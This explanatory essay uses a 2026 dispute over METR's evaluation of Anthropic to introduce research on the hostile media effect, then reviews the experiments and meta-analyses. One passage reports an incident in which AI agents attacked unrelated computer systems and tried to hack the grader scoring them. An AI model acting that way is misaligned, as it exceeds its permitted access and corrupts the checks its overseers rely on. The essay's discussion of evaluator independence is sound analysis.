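# Why partisans on both sides see AI safety communicators and evaluators as biased

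## The dispute over who can judge AI risk

The hostile media effect is the tendency of people with strong views on a dispute to see even-handed coverage of it as biased against their side. Psychologists have tested it since 1985, first with news reports and later with other institutions that people expect to be neutral, such as the police, prosecutors and online platforms. Researchers call anyone strongly committed to one side of a dispute a partisan, whether or not the sides follow party lines.

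In the autumn of 2026, a dispute broke out in the United States over whom the public should trust to judge the risks of artificial intelligence. Much of it concerned METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. Some critics accused METR and its allies of exaggerating the danger. Others accused METR of going easy on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the companies METR assesses. Several made both accusations at once. These opposite complaints about one organization look like the hostile media effect, but they could also arise if some of the critics were right.

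### What communicators, evaluators and auditors do

A communicator is a scientist, writer, campaigner or official who tells the public about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in 2023 to do this full-time, according to Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Some communicators also run AI companies. Communicators' most serious claims are about events that have not happened, so nobody can look up whether they are true.

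A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests an AI system or reviews the developer's claims about its safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an example of the latter. In the report under review, Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the confidential passages, and METR's staff wrote their own assessment of the argument. Apollo Research, another evaluator, describes the job in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims.

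An auditor checks a company against a stated standard or legal duty, as an accountant checks a firm's books against accounting rules. People often confuse auditing with evaluation, and METR corrected this mistake in an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It wrote that it had not audited anything, that its work on GPT-4 and Claude had consisted of informal pilots, and that its priority was the science of evaluation. Much of what worries people about AI isn't covered by an agreed standard, so an evaluator also has to decide what to measure and what level is too high. Outsiders suspect bias in these decisions because they rely heavily on judgement.

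Few readers can check the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for keeping much of the evidence private: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the material to outside evaluators, who then publish their reasoning and conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released that November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even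 the people who saw everything had trouble interpreting it, because much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

A reader in this position can hardly judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, so it is easier to ask what sort of people reached it, who their friends are and who pays them. Readers who ask this about METR soon find connections to effective altruism.

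Effective altruism is a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill in 2009. Many followers came to see a catastrophe from advanced AI as one of the worst harms anyone could prevent, so some took safety jobs at the leading AI companies, and groups linked to the movement have funded safety research for years, as *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains.

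### September 2026

The dispute began on 7 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes what followed. Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed in public, and dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Within days, other people were calling the affair staged. Parker Thayer, a researcher, studied how the resignation thread spread and found that accounts belonging to people who fear extinction from AI had amplified it in its first minutes. Thayer also pointed out that donors who fund such people had invested in Anthropic, and saw the affair as a well-funded publicity operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called it a "psy op" whose organisers had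 begun preparing long before. Thayer and Musk were both alleging that people had exaggerated the danger for an ulterior motive.

Alexander later sorted suspicions of this kind into three stories. In one, companies talk about danger because a product powerful enough to kill everyone would also seem capable of office work. In another, they want to draw attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. In the third and most popular, regulatory capture, they frighten legislators into writing rules so strict that only a few large, well-connected companies may build AI. Alexander rejects all three, arguing that researchers with no company affiliation are as worried as those inside, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was already debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. These are good reasons to think the warnings are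 sincere, but weaker evidence that they are accurate, because people can hold a mistaken belief for many years without a financial motive.

The proposal that brought METR into the argument appeared on the weekend of 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about the need for this. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI. And in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

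Amodei set out three steps: embedded evaluators at each leading company, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. An embedded evaluator is a third party, such as Amodei's example METR, with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. It would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. A promise to slow down means little if outsiders can't check it, and Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for verification. The essay compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, without waiting for competitors. Amodei also said the company's earlier warnings had brought accusations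 of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the proposal, and so did Musk, only days after the "psy op" remark. Karpf (2026) was less impressed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be policing itself at all. Karpf's objection is to the company's self-interest, so it would apply even if every warning in the essay were true.

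The administration's reply was harsher. On 14 September President Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how personal Trump's campaign against "AI doomers" became. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to push the military around. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was also using memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

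All these officials alleged alarmism, which they said would slow American development and give China an advantage. The remarks Scribner collected are about the movement's beliefs and influence, and none disputes a particular test or finding. Nolan and Forlini suggest a political motive for attacking effective altruism, which is to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation.

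The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House, Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. In it, the adviser blamed effective altruism for building an "AI-doom pipeline" and called the ties between the movement and Anthropic's leaders "the Anthropic knot." Dario Amodei has denied being a member of the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she does not identify with the term.

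Conservative commentators outside government criticized METR itself, often on different grounds. On 16 September, Eagleman (2026), in *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*, shared a New York Post article about METR, calling the group a "far-left" effective altruist outfit and saying that its place inside Anthropic amounted to "the same circle grading its own homework". Although the label is political, the underlying complaint is that METR would be too lenient with its friends.

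In a post on X on 14 September that called for a Congressional investigation, Bass (2026) alleged both kinds of bias and argued that each reinforces the other. According to Bass, a foundation that holds a great deal of Anthropic stock funds much of the AI safety world, including METR. If Anthropic failed, that funding would shrink, so METR could not risk a verdict that would ruin the company. If Anthropic thrived, the same money would pay for more articles about catastrophe, and frightened readers would demand more evaluators. Bass concluded that METR could not be trusted on Anthropic's models or on AI in general. The claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is overstated, because METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and the money Bass describes reaches it indirectly, through donors.

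The Foundation for Freedom Online, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as censorship, made a similar double charge a week later in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). The group depicts a system in which safety organisations produce alarming incidents, charities subsidise journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power, while investors in the AI companies support the bodies that assess those companies. It describes METR as Anthropic's "favored" evaluator. The group is more worried about free speech, and sees the evaluators as successors to the experts who once helped decide what people could post on social media.

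The most detailed case that evaluators are too lenient came from Gyges (2026), who thinks AI companies need far more oversight than METR could give. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* answers no, and objects above all to the comparison with banking. A bank supervisor works for the government and has legal authority, whereas METR would enter Anthropic by an invitation that Anthropic could withdraw. Gyges also points to close personal ties between the two staffs, some of which METR had itself disclosed, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

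Only part of that is a claim about bias. Even impartial evaluators would struggle if they were too few or if the company could dismiss them. Gyges praises METR's professionalism and candour, and seems angrier with Amodei for suggesting that METR resembles a regulator than with METR itself.

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that by 18 September, critics in Washington had singled out individuals at METR both for ties to effective altruism and for ties to the companies they would be policing. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top companies, yet the White House preferred that the industry find ways to police itself. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former company employees are well suited to evaluating models.

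### The Forum's letter and the autumn that followed

On the same day the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluating organisations, published an open letter on the terms that embedded evaluators ought to demand. Transluce's *Governance* page identifies Transluce, itself an evaluator, as the network's founder and chair. The signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked for five things:

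- evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the companies, and that accept no payment contingent on what they find;
- several evaluating organisations at each company, with different viewpoints and freedom to say where they disagree;
- publication of methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to narrow and time-limited redactions;
- protection against retaliation, including funding that would survive an unflattering report;
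- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

Parts of the letter read like a reply to Gyges, although the two texts are only two days apart. The letter contains a standard that people who doubt METR's independence can use to judge it, but nothing that would answer people who think the whole subject is a hoax.

The companies then began to let evaluators in. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of all four assessors but criticized OpenAI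 for giving them less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September.

Joe Bak-Coleman's criticism, published on 28 November, is harder to assign to either side. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) dismisses as "crank" the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity, as a partisan of faster development would. But he also argues that the Forum's own members fail its demand for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, because people and money circulate among AI companies, effective altruist charities and evaluating organisations. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell in place of the AI companies. In his view, then, the public talk of extinction errs towards alarm, and the evaluators are likely to err in the companies' favour.

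A blunter sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), followed on 3 December. It finds loopholes in the Forum's written standard on independence and illustrates them with an invented evaluator who writes a favourable report on a company while hoping for a job there.

### Party camps and issue camps

The split over AI safety only partly follows party lines. The officials who attacked effective altruism all serve or advise a Republican president, and Democrats made up most of the members of Congress who responded to Coxon. But Curi and Caputo describe concern about AI safety as bipartisan, and they quote a Democratic donor, an investor in an AI company, who called what effective altruists say about it "bullshit". Gyauch-Lewis (2026) attacks the movement from the left, arguing in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon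 Valley's elite adopted it because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. In that account effective altruism serves the industry, whereas Sacks and Michael think it holds the industry back.

People's positions on AI explain more of this dispute than their party does. One camp wants to slow AI down, and it includes Amodei and Coxon in different ways, although Coxon left Amodei's company in protest. Another camp wants to speed AI up, and its most prominent voices are Trump and Sacks. A third wants attention for the harms AI is doing now and tends to regard talk of extinction as a distraction. People in any of these camps can vote for either party, and not everyone fits a camp. Musk, for example, called a warning about AI a psychological operation and welcomed a proposal to slow AI down within one week.

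The camps can also agree, as when people from both signed the Forum's letter. The signatories included Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who, by Alexander's account, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent. They also included Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against discrimination by systems already in use, and a member of METR's policy staff, who signed in a personal capacity.

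The hostile media effect fits some of the accusations better than others. It predicts that each camp will see METR as leaning towards its opponents. People who want AI to move faster do call the safety world alarmist, and Gyges, who wants firmer oversight, calls METR too close to the company. Bass, the Foundation for Freedom Online and Bak-Coleman fit less well because they make both complaints. The two complaints are compatible, since an organisation could overstate the dangers of AI in general and still be gentle with the one company whose success its donors depend on.

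METR's November assessment shows how little one finding can do to settle the dispute. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive was calling for restraint. This is awkward for an evaluator to publish about its host, and it counts against the idea that METR publishes only what Anthropic likes. Yet readers convinced that METR is alarmist could take the finding as more alarmism, while those convinced that it works for Anthropic could take it as an advertisement to investors. Most of the underlying evidence is redacted, so neither group has much with which to check its suspicion.

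The suspicion has some basis, since METR has acknowledged some of the social ties its critics complain about. But people with opposing goals for AI policy have looked at those same ties and become certain of different biases. How much of their suspicion comes from habits of perception, and how much is fair?

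## Experiments in which both sides call the same report biased

Complaints from partisans cannot settle that question, no matter how many there are. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper pointed out that the accused media may actually be biased, and that people sometimes allege bias as a tactic to get better treatment in future. Partisans who are happy with the coverage also tend to keep quiet, so outsiders hear mainly from the angry ones. The same problem arises with METR's critics, who volunteered their complaints. To avoid it, the three Stanford psychologists showed people from opposing camps the same news and asked them all the same questions.

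Vallone and colleagues first looked for the effect by telephoning 160 registered voters three days before the 1980 presidential election. Of these, 66 per cent said the media had generally been fair. Among those who did see a bias, 89 per cent thought it ran against the candidate they supported. But the voters had all followed different news, and someone who read only friendly papers would have had less to complain about. After the election, the psychologists gave supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan particular articles to rate, and the effect did not appear. Few of the participants felt strongly about either man, and the contest was over. The psychologists concluded that they needed an issue people were still fighting about. They were also somewhat reassured that their questions did not produce accusations of bias by themselves.

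### The Beirut broadcasts

In September 1982, Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Chatila in Beirut, shortly after Israeli forces moved into the west of the city. American television networks spent days discussing how far Israel was responsible. Vallone and colleagues compiled six segments, totaling 36 minutes, from the national news on NBC, ABC and CBS. They chose the segments with the most detail and film footage, and nobody had measured how balanced they were.

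Within six weeks of the events, the psychologists had recruited 144 Stanford students, some through pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Sixty-eight described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. At the start, the pro-Israeli students gave Israel an average of 22 per cent of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students gave it 57 per cent. Most of the students then watched the tape in small groups that included all three kinds of viewer, and filled in a questionnaire immediately afterwards.

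The main question asked how the programmes had treated Israel, on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as "fair and impartial". The pro-Israeli students' average was 2.9 and the pro-Arab students' was 6.7. Both camps therefore put the same 36 minutes about two points away from fair, in opposite directions. Their other answers followed the same pattern:

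| Question | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Attention to Israel's role (1 = too much, 9 = not enough) | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Personal views of the programmes' editors (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
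| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of undecided viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The strangest result is in the last row: each camp expected the broadcasts to push undecided viewers towards the other side. The pro-Israeli students thought 68 per cent of such viewers would turn more negative towards Israel, while the pro-Arab students thought 37 per cent would. Vallone and colleagues thought this was perhaps their most important finding about how partisans see content, because wishful thinking would have led each camp to expect undecided viewers to come round to its own view.

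The neutral students also saw some bias against Israel. A chapter on the effect in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* describes them as seeing the coverage as relatively balanced, but their average rating of 3.8 was more than a point to the anti-Israel side of the scale's midpoint, and they were closer to the pro-Israeli students on every question. Vallone and colleagues cautioned against taking this as evidence that the pro-Israeli students were right. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned towards it without realising. Also, only the neutral students who knew little about the conflict shared the pro-Israeli view of the coverage, while the better-informed ones were about midway between the two camps.

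In both groups, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side, possibly because people who know more can think of more facts that a programme left out. The correlation was .31 among pro-Israeli students and .41 among pro-Arab students. The psychologists had also written a 16-question quiz to measure knowledge objectively, but disputes about the facts made it hard to score. Students who knew more also tended to be more emotionally involved, so the experiment could not fully separate the effects of knowledge and emotion.

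### Absolute and relative effects

In the absolute hostile media effect, two camps put the same report on opposite sides of the neutral point, as they did with the Beirut tape. Many real reports do lean one way, however. In the relative hostile media effect, both camps agree which way a report leans, but each sees it as less favourable to its own side than the other camp does. Suppose an article plainly favours strict rules for AI. On a nine-point scale where 5 is neutral and 9 means heavily in favour of strict rules, people who want such rules might rate it 6, and people who oppose them might rate it 8.

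In *The Hostile Media Effect*, Krismer (2020) credits the idea of the relative effect to a 2001 paper by Gunther and three co-authors on the use of primates in laboratory research. The idea made the subject easier to study, because experimenters who only compare two camps don't have to prove that the report was neutral.

By 2015, when Perloff reviewed the first thirty years of research, scores of experiments and surveys had followed the Beirut study. The *Handbook* chapter lists replications on genetically modified food, election campaigns, global warming and a strike at the delivery company UPS. One came from Singapore, where the government is widely known to control the press.

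### How large the effect is

In 2011, Hansen and Kim published a meta-analysis combining 34 studies of the hostile media effect. They found an average correlation of r = .296, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .223 to .367. The meta-analysis is still a standard reference, and *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News*, a 2026 study of Korean and Chinese viewers, cites it as evidence that the effect is robust.

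Krismer repeated the exercise for a master's thesis at the University of Vienna. Krismer preregistered the thesis, putting the analysis plan on record in advance, which left less freedom to pick a flattering method later. From 1,160 candidate publications, Krismer kept 23 studies, which contained 46 comparisons between two camps. The average effect was g = 0.67, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.93. Hedges' g is the difference between the two camps' average ratings divided by the standard deviation (how much ratings vary within a camp), with a slight correction for small samples.

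The two averages look different because they are on different scales. For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts to a standardised difference d by the formula

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

With r = .296, this gives 0.592 / 0.955, or about 0.62. Hansen and Kim's interval becomes about 0.46 to 0.79, which lies entirely inside Krismer's. The two results agree closely, but they are not fully independent, because 12 of Krismer's 23 studies were also in the earlier analysis.

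If the two camps did not differ, there would be a 50 per cent chance that a random member of the first camp saw a report as less friendly to that camp's side than a random member of the second did. With g = 0.67 and ratings that follow a bell curve, the chance is about 68 per cent, and the ends of Krismer's interval correspond to about 62 and 74 per cent. In roughly a third of such pairs, then, the ratings fall the other way round. The effect in the Beirut study was much larger. Krismer calculates it as g = 2.24, the largest of all 46, which corresponds to about 94 per cent.

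Krismer's 46 results also vary widely around the average, from −0.49 to 2.24. In the five results below zero, each camp tended to see the report as friendlier to its own side than its opponents did. The effect was 2.08 in the Singapore study, nearly as large as in Beirut, but only 0.02 in a 2011 experiment by Feldman. Differences between studies account for about 80 per cent of the variation, and sampling error for less than 8 per cent. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a new topic and a new audience.

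### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The two meta-analyses disagree about whether involvement, roughly how much people care about an issue, explains this variation. Hansen and Kim found that involvement made the effect stronger, though the result only just passed the usual test of significance (p = .045). Krismer found no significant influence. The average effect was 0.62 in the studies Krismer classed as high in involvement and 0.81 in those classed as low, the opposite of what one would expect.

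Much of this disagreement comes from how they sorted the studies. Hansen and Kim called a sample highly involved if it was recruited from an interest group, and less involved if it was picked at random. Krismer objected that people picked at random can care intensely about a prominent political question. Sindermann (2024), who studied perceptions of news about immigration in Germany, also found Hansen and Kim's definition of involvement unclear. But Krismer's own rule is blunt, because Krismer counted a study as high in involvement only if the researchers had measured opinions on a two-sided scale beforehand and dropped everyone near the middle. Every other study counted as low, including one on the Bosnian war and one on the UPS strike, whose participants may well have cared a lot.

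Krismer's result is also imprecise. The true effect in the "low" studies could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 smaller than in the "high" ones to 0.80 larger. Comparisons within single studies support Hansen and Kim's answer more clearly. In the Beirut experiment, for example, the more involved students saw more bias. According to the *Handbook* chapter, researchers who sample the general population also tend to find weaker effects than those who recruit committed partisans. Involvement probably matters, but nobody has a good estimate of how much, and researchers disagree about what kind matters. In one South Korean study described in the chapter, students saw more hostile bias when an issue touched their personal values, but not when it was merely likely to affect their future.

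Krismer's result on reach, the size of the audience a message is thought to have, needs similar care. Reports that seemed meant for a wide public had an average effect of 0.71, against 0.20 for material such as a student essay. This large difference was not significant after Krismer corrected for multiple tests (p = .07), but the low-reach group had only five comparisons, from three studies. That is too little evidence to tell whether reach changes the effect, and the experiments that vary reach directly are a better guide.

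The absolute and relative forms did not differ significantly either (p = .34), although the average effects were 0.83 and 0.35. Krismer sorted the studies by their results, counting a study as absolute if the camps' averages fell on opposite sides of the midpoint and as relative if they fell on the same side. Averages that are far apart are more likely to have the midpoint between them, so this method would tend to put the larger effects in the absolute group whatever the reports were like, which may explain part of the gap between 0.83 and 0.35.

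Krismer found that only the year of publication influenced the size of the effect, which fell by about 0.06 per year (p = .002). The enormous result of the Beirut study, the only one from before 2001, cannot explain the whole trend, because the five comparisons published in 2001 and 2002 range from 0.89 to 1.49, while the largest since 2012 is 1.06. Krismer mentions a pattern known from other fields, in which the first studies of a phenomenon produce extreme results and later ones are more modest. Later researchers may also have chosen milder topics. The effect for a new report today would probably be below 0.67 and well below the Beirut result.

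### How far to trust the averages

Krismer also criticized the 2011 analysis for reasons other than the definition of involvement. When Hansen and Kim looked for influences on the effect, they weighted every study equally, so a small, imprecise study counted as much as a large one. They did not report using the standard transformation for averaging correlations. They also combined studies that had measured different things. Some were surveys that asked about news coverage in general, so respondents may have had different coverage in mind, and each may have judged it correctly. Another study asked viewers how biased they found Fox News, CNN and *The Daily Show*, but not in which direction, so its results cannot show whether anyone thought the bias was against them.

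Krismer included only experiments in which two opposing camps rated the same material on a scale from bias for one side to bias for the other. Krismer excluded 22 of the 34 earlier studies because they did not meet these criteria, reported too few numbers to calculate an effect, or could not be found or obtained. The average hardly changed, which suggests that the faults Krismer identified had little effect on it. Those faults matter more for the finding on involvement, which relied on the unweighted analysis and was only just significant.

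An average of published research can be too high, because journals prefer striking results and researchers leave failed studies unpublished. Krismer included unpublished theses to reduce this problem and ran four tests for it. In the first, called p-curve, 82 per cent of the significant results had p-values below .01. They would bunch just under .05 if researchers had been straining to reach that threshold. Two related methods, which estimate the effect after allowing for missing studies, gave 0.68 and 0.55. The fourth test, which checks whether imprecise studies report suspiciously large effects, was not significant.

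These results are reassuring, but Krismer notes that many of the 46 numbers came from preliminary checks or side questions in studies about something else. Journals would not have accepted or rejected those papers because of these numbers, so there was little selection for the tests to detect. Three of the tests also had to treat comparisons from the same study as separate studies.

### Experiments since 2020

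The largest recent tests come from the United States. *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* (Lo Iacono and Daniel Dores Cruz, 2022) describes two preregistered experiments from the summer of 2020. Participants, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, read a short, real news item that both Fox News and CNN had covered. In the first experiment, with 817 people, a police officer either killed or saved a civilian. In the second, with 819 people, citizens either obeyed COVID-19 social-distancing orders or protested against them. Each item had the same wording for everyone who read it, but half the participants saw the Fox logo and half saw CNN's. They then rated the item for balance, accuracy, fairness and similar qualities, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 (unbiased) to 4 (biased).

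Strong conservatives saw more bias when the item came from CNN, and strong liberals saw more in the COVID-19 stories when they came from Fox. The researchers estimated that moving from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative" changes the effect of the logo by about 1.4 points for the protest story, 1.2 for the story about obeying the rules and 0.9 for the one about the killing. This held after they allowed for what people had thought of each channel some weeks earlier. The logo made no significant difference for the story of the officer who saved a life. Like the failed test after the 1980 election, this suggests that the effect depends on the subject being disputed.

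The logo had little effect on whether people would share the story. The only difference was on the item about obeying the rules, where conservatives were slightly more willing to share the Fox version. Apparently, people can think a report is biased and still be about as willing to share it, at least when asked in a survey.

These experiments are large and careful, but they test something narrower than the Beirut study did. Participants rated how biased the item was but did not have to say which side it was biased against. The experiments would not have qualified under Krismer's rules. They are strong evidence that people distrust a report more when it comes from the other side's channel, but weaker evidence that people see a report as hostile when they have no opinion about its source.

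Kaufhold (2024) varied both the content and the channel in a national panel of 1,332 Americans (40 per cent Democrats, 40 per cent Republicans and 20 per cent independents). Partisans found the other side's content hostile, but not the rival channel, Fox News or MSNBC. The channel result does not fit easily with the 2020 experiments, in which changing only the logo was enough to make a report seem hostile. The content result is less surprising, because content made for the other side often is hostile, and people who notice this are perceiving it correctly.

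*In the Eye of the Beholder* is the closest recent match to the original, also covering Israel and Palestine but using photographs instead of television news. Supporters of each side saw a balanced series of photographs as biased towards the other side, regardless of how large the audience was supposed to be. The effect need not be equally strong on both sides of an issue. In Sindermann's preregistered survey of 212 people in Germany, the perception that news about immigrants was biased was associated mainly with very negative attitudes towards immigrants. But Sindermann asked about news coverage in general, so we cannot tell from the survey whether those people were wrong.

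### The missing measure of fairness

The effect is usually defined in terms of even-handed coverage, yet hardly any of these studies establish that the coverage was even-handed. Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, gave 102 people a *New York Times* article about a knife attack on Israelis. Litovsky alone judged the article to be purely descriptive, with no obvious bias. A sceptical reader could ask whether a story about an attack on one side can be neutral, however carefully it is worded, since someone chose to report that event. Litovsky also cites a review of 59 studies that found negligible bias in American reporting on presidential campaigns since 1948. That review is useful evidence about election news as a whole, but it does not show that any single article or broadcast was unbiased.

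Vallone and colleagues acknowledged in 1985 that they had no objective measure of fairness, and they left it to others to analyse the content of the broadcasts. Their experiment shows that the two camps cannot both have been right about the same tape, but not how far off each one was. If the neutral students' rating of 3.8 was correct, the pro-Israeli students were off by less than one point and the pro-Arab students by almost three. If 5 was correct, both were off by about two. One camp could even have been exactly right, with the other's error accounting for the whole gap.

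The students in the Beirut study all answered the same question, whereas METR's critics often answer different ones. A fair comparison would require giving a single METR report to people who want AI slowed down and people who want it sped up, then asking both groups which way it leans and whom it would persuade.

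## How a fair report comes to look hostile

If someone ran that comparison and both groups called the METR report hostile, we could not tell from their ratings how two opposed groups had reached the same complaint. To judge a report, readers have to take in its contents, decide which side each part helps, and compare the whole with their idea of a fair report. Partisans could differ at any of these steps.

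### Three ways to disagree about one text

The chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* distinguishes three processes. In selective recall, each side remembers the hostile parts of a report better than the friendly ones. In selective categorisation, both sides remember the same passages, but each classes the neutral or mixed ones as hostile. In the third process, different standards, both sides agree about what the report contained and whom it helped, but each thinks the other side's claims did not deserve the space.

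A news story might quote one scientist who expects AI to cause a catastrophe and one who doesn't, and add that no AI system has caused one yet. A campaigner for strict rules might later remember only the sceptical scientist, which would be selective recall. The campaigner might also take the remark as false comfort while an opponent of rules takes the word "yet" as a threat, which would be selective categorisation. Or the two readers might apply different standards. They might agree that the remark was neutral and that each scientist got one paragraph, but still complain because each thinks the other side's scientist is a crank whom the reporter should have left out.

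The chapter traces selective categorisation to an older idea, social judgement theory. On any issue, people find some range of claims acceptable and another range objectionable, and strongly committed people have a wider objectionable range. They therefore object to more of any given report, including passages that a less committed reader would pass over.

### Which process the experiments support

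Vallone and colleagues suspected that more than one process was at work, and used colours to explain. Suppose one camp thinks the truth about a conflict is black and the other thinks it is white. Both will object to a grey report, even if they agree that it is grey. But they may also disagree about its colour, with the first camp seeing it as nearly white and the second as nearly black.

The students in the Beirut study seem to have disagreed about both what the programmes contained and whether that content was fair. The pro-Arab students reported far more favourable references to Israel than the pro-Israeli students did. When the psychologists controlled statistically for differences in perceived content, the two camps still gave very different ratings of bias. They also disagreed about whether the programmes had judged Israel by the same standard as other countries. On a scale from 1 (a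 higher standard) to 7 (a lower one), the pro-Israeli students averaged 2.1 and the pro-Arab students 5.0.

A statistical adjustment like this depends on an accurate measure of what people perceived, and percentages that students estimate after 36 minutes of television are rough. Part of the disagreement about content therefore remains after the adjustment and looks like a disagreement about standards. The psychologists also acknowledged that they could not tell whether partisans had focused on different things, remembered different things, or interpreted the same things differently.

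Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1994), in *The Causes of Hostile Media Judgments*, added a memory test. They showed television news about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and about abortion to people on both sides of each issue. Partisans on the Middle East thought the coverage was biased against them, as in the Beirut study, but the pattern for abortion was much less consistent. When participants classed particular items in the programmes, they tended to class them as favourable to their own side. This selective categorisation should have made the coverage seem friendlier, so it worked against the hostile media effect.

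Ten years later, Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart tested the three processes against each other and reached a different conclusion. They gave partisans the same story, telling some that it was a news article and others that it was a student's essay. Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2007) summarise the results in *Group Allegiances and Perceptions of Media Bias*. Both sides noticed and remembered the same content, but each classed a disproportionate amount of it as favourable to its opponents. Readers' views on the issue were also linked to how accurate they thought the story was, which suggests that they applied different standards. But this link was equally strong for the article and the essay, so different standards cannot explain why only the article seemed hostile.

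That argument shows that different standards alone cannot produce the effect, though they could still add to it. The *Handbook* chapter cites two later tests that also favour selective categorisation, and Big Think's *The Psychology of Why the Right and the Left Believe in Media* presents it as the explanation researchers believe. That somewhat overstates the evidence, since Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken found categorisation running the opposite way. The case against selective recall is firmer, because Ariyanto and colleagues cite four studies, by different teams, that give it no support.

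### What readers believe before they start

People can also judge a report biased without examining it closely. Before showing the programmes, Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken asked participants whether the American media in general favoured the Israeli or the Palestinian side. People who already thought the media were against their side were somewhat more likely to see the programmes that way. The link was weak, but it did not depend on their attitudes to the conflict or on what they remembered. The psychologists suggested that people use their general belief about the media as a shortcut when judging a particular broadcast.

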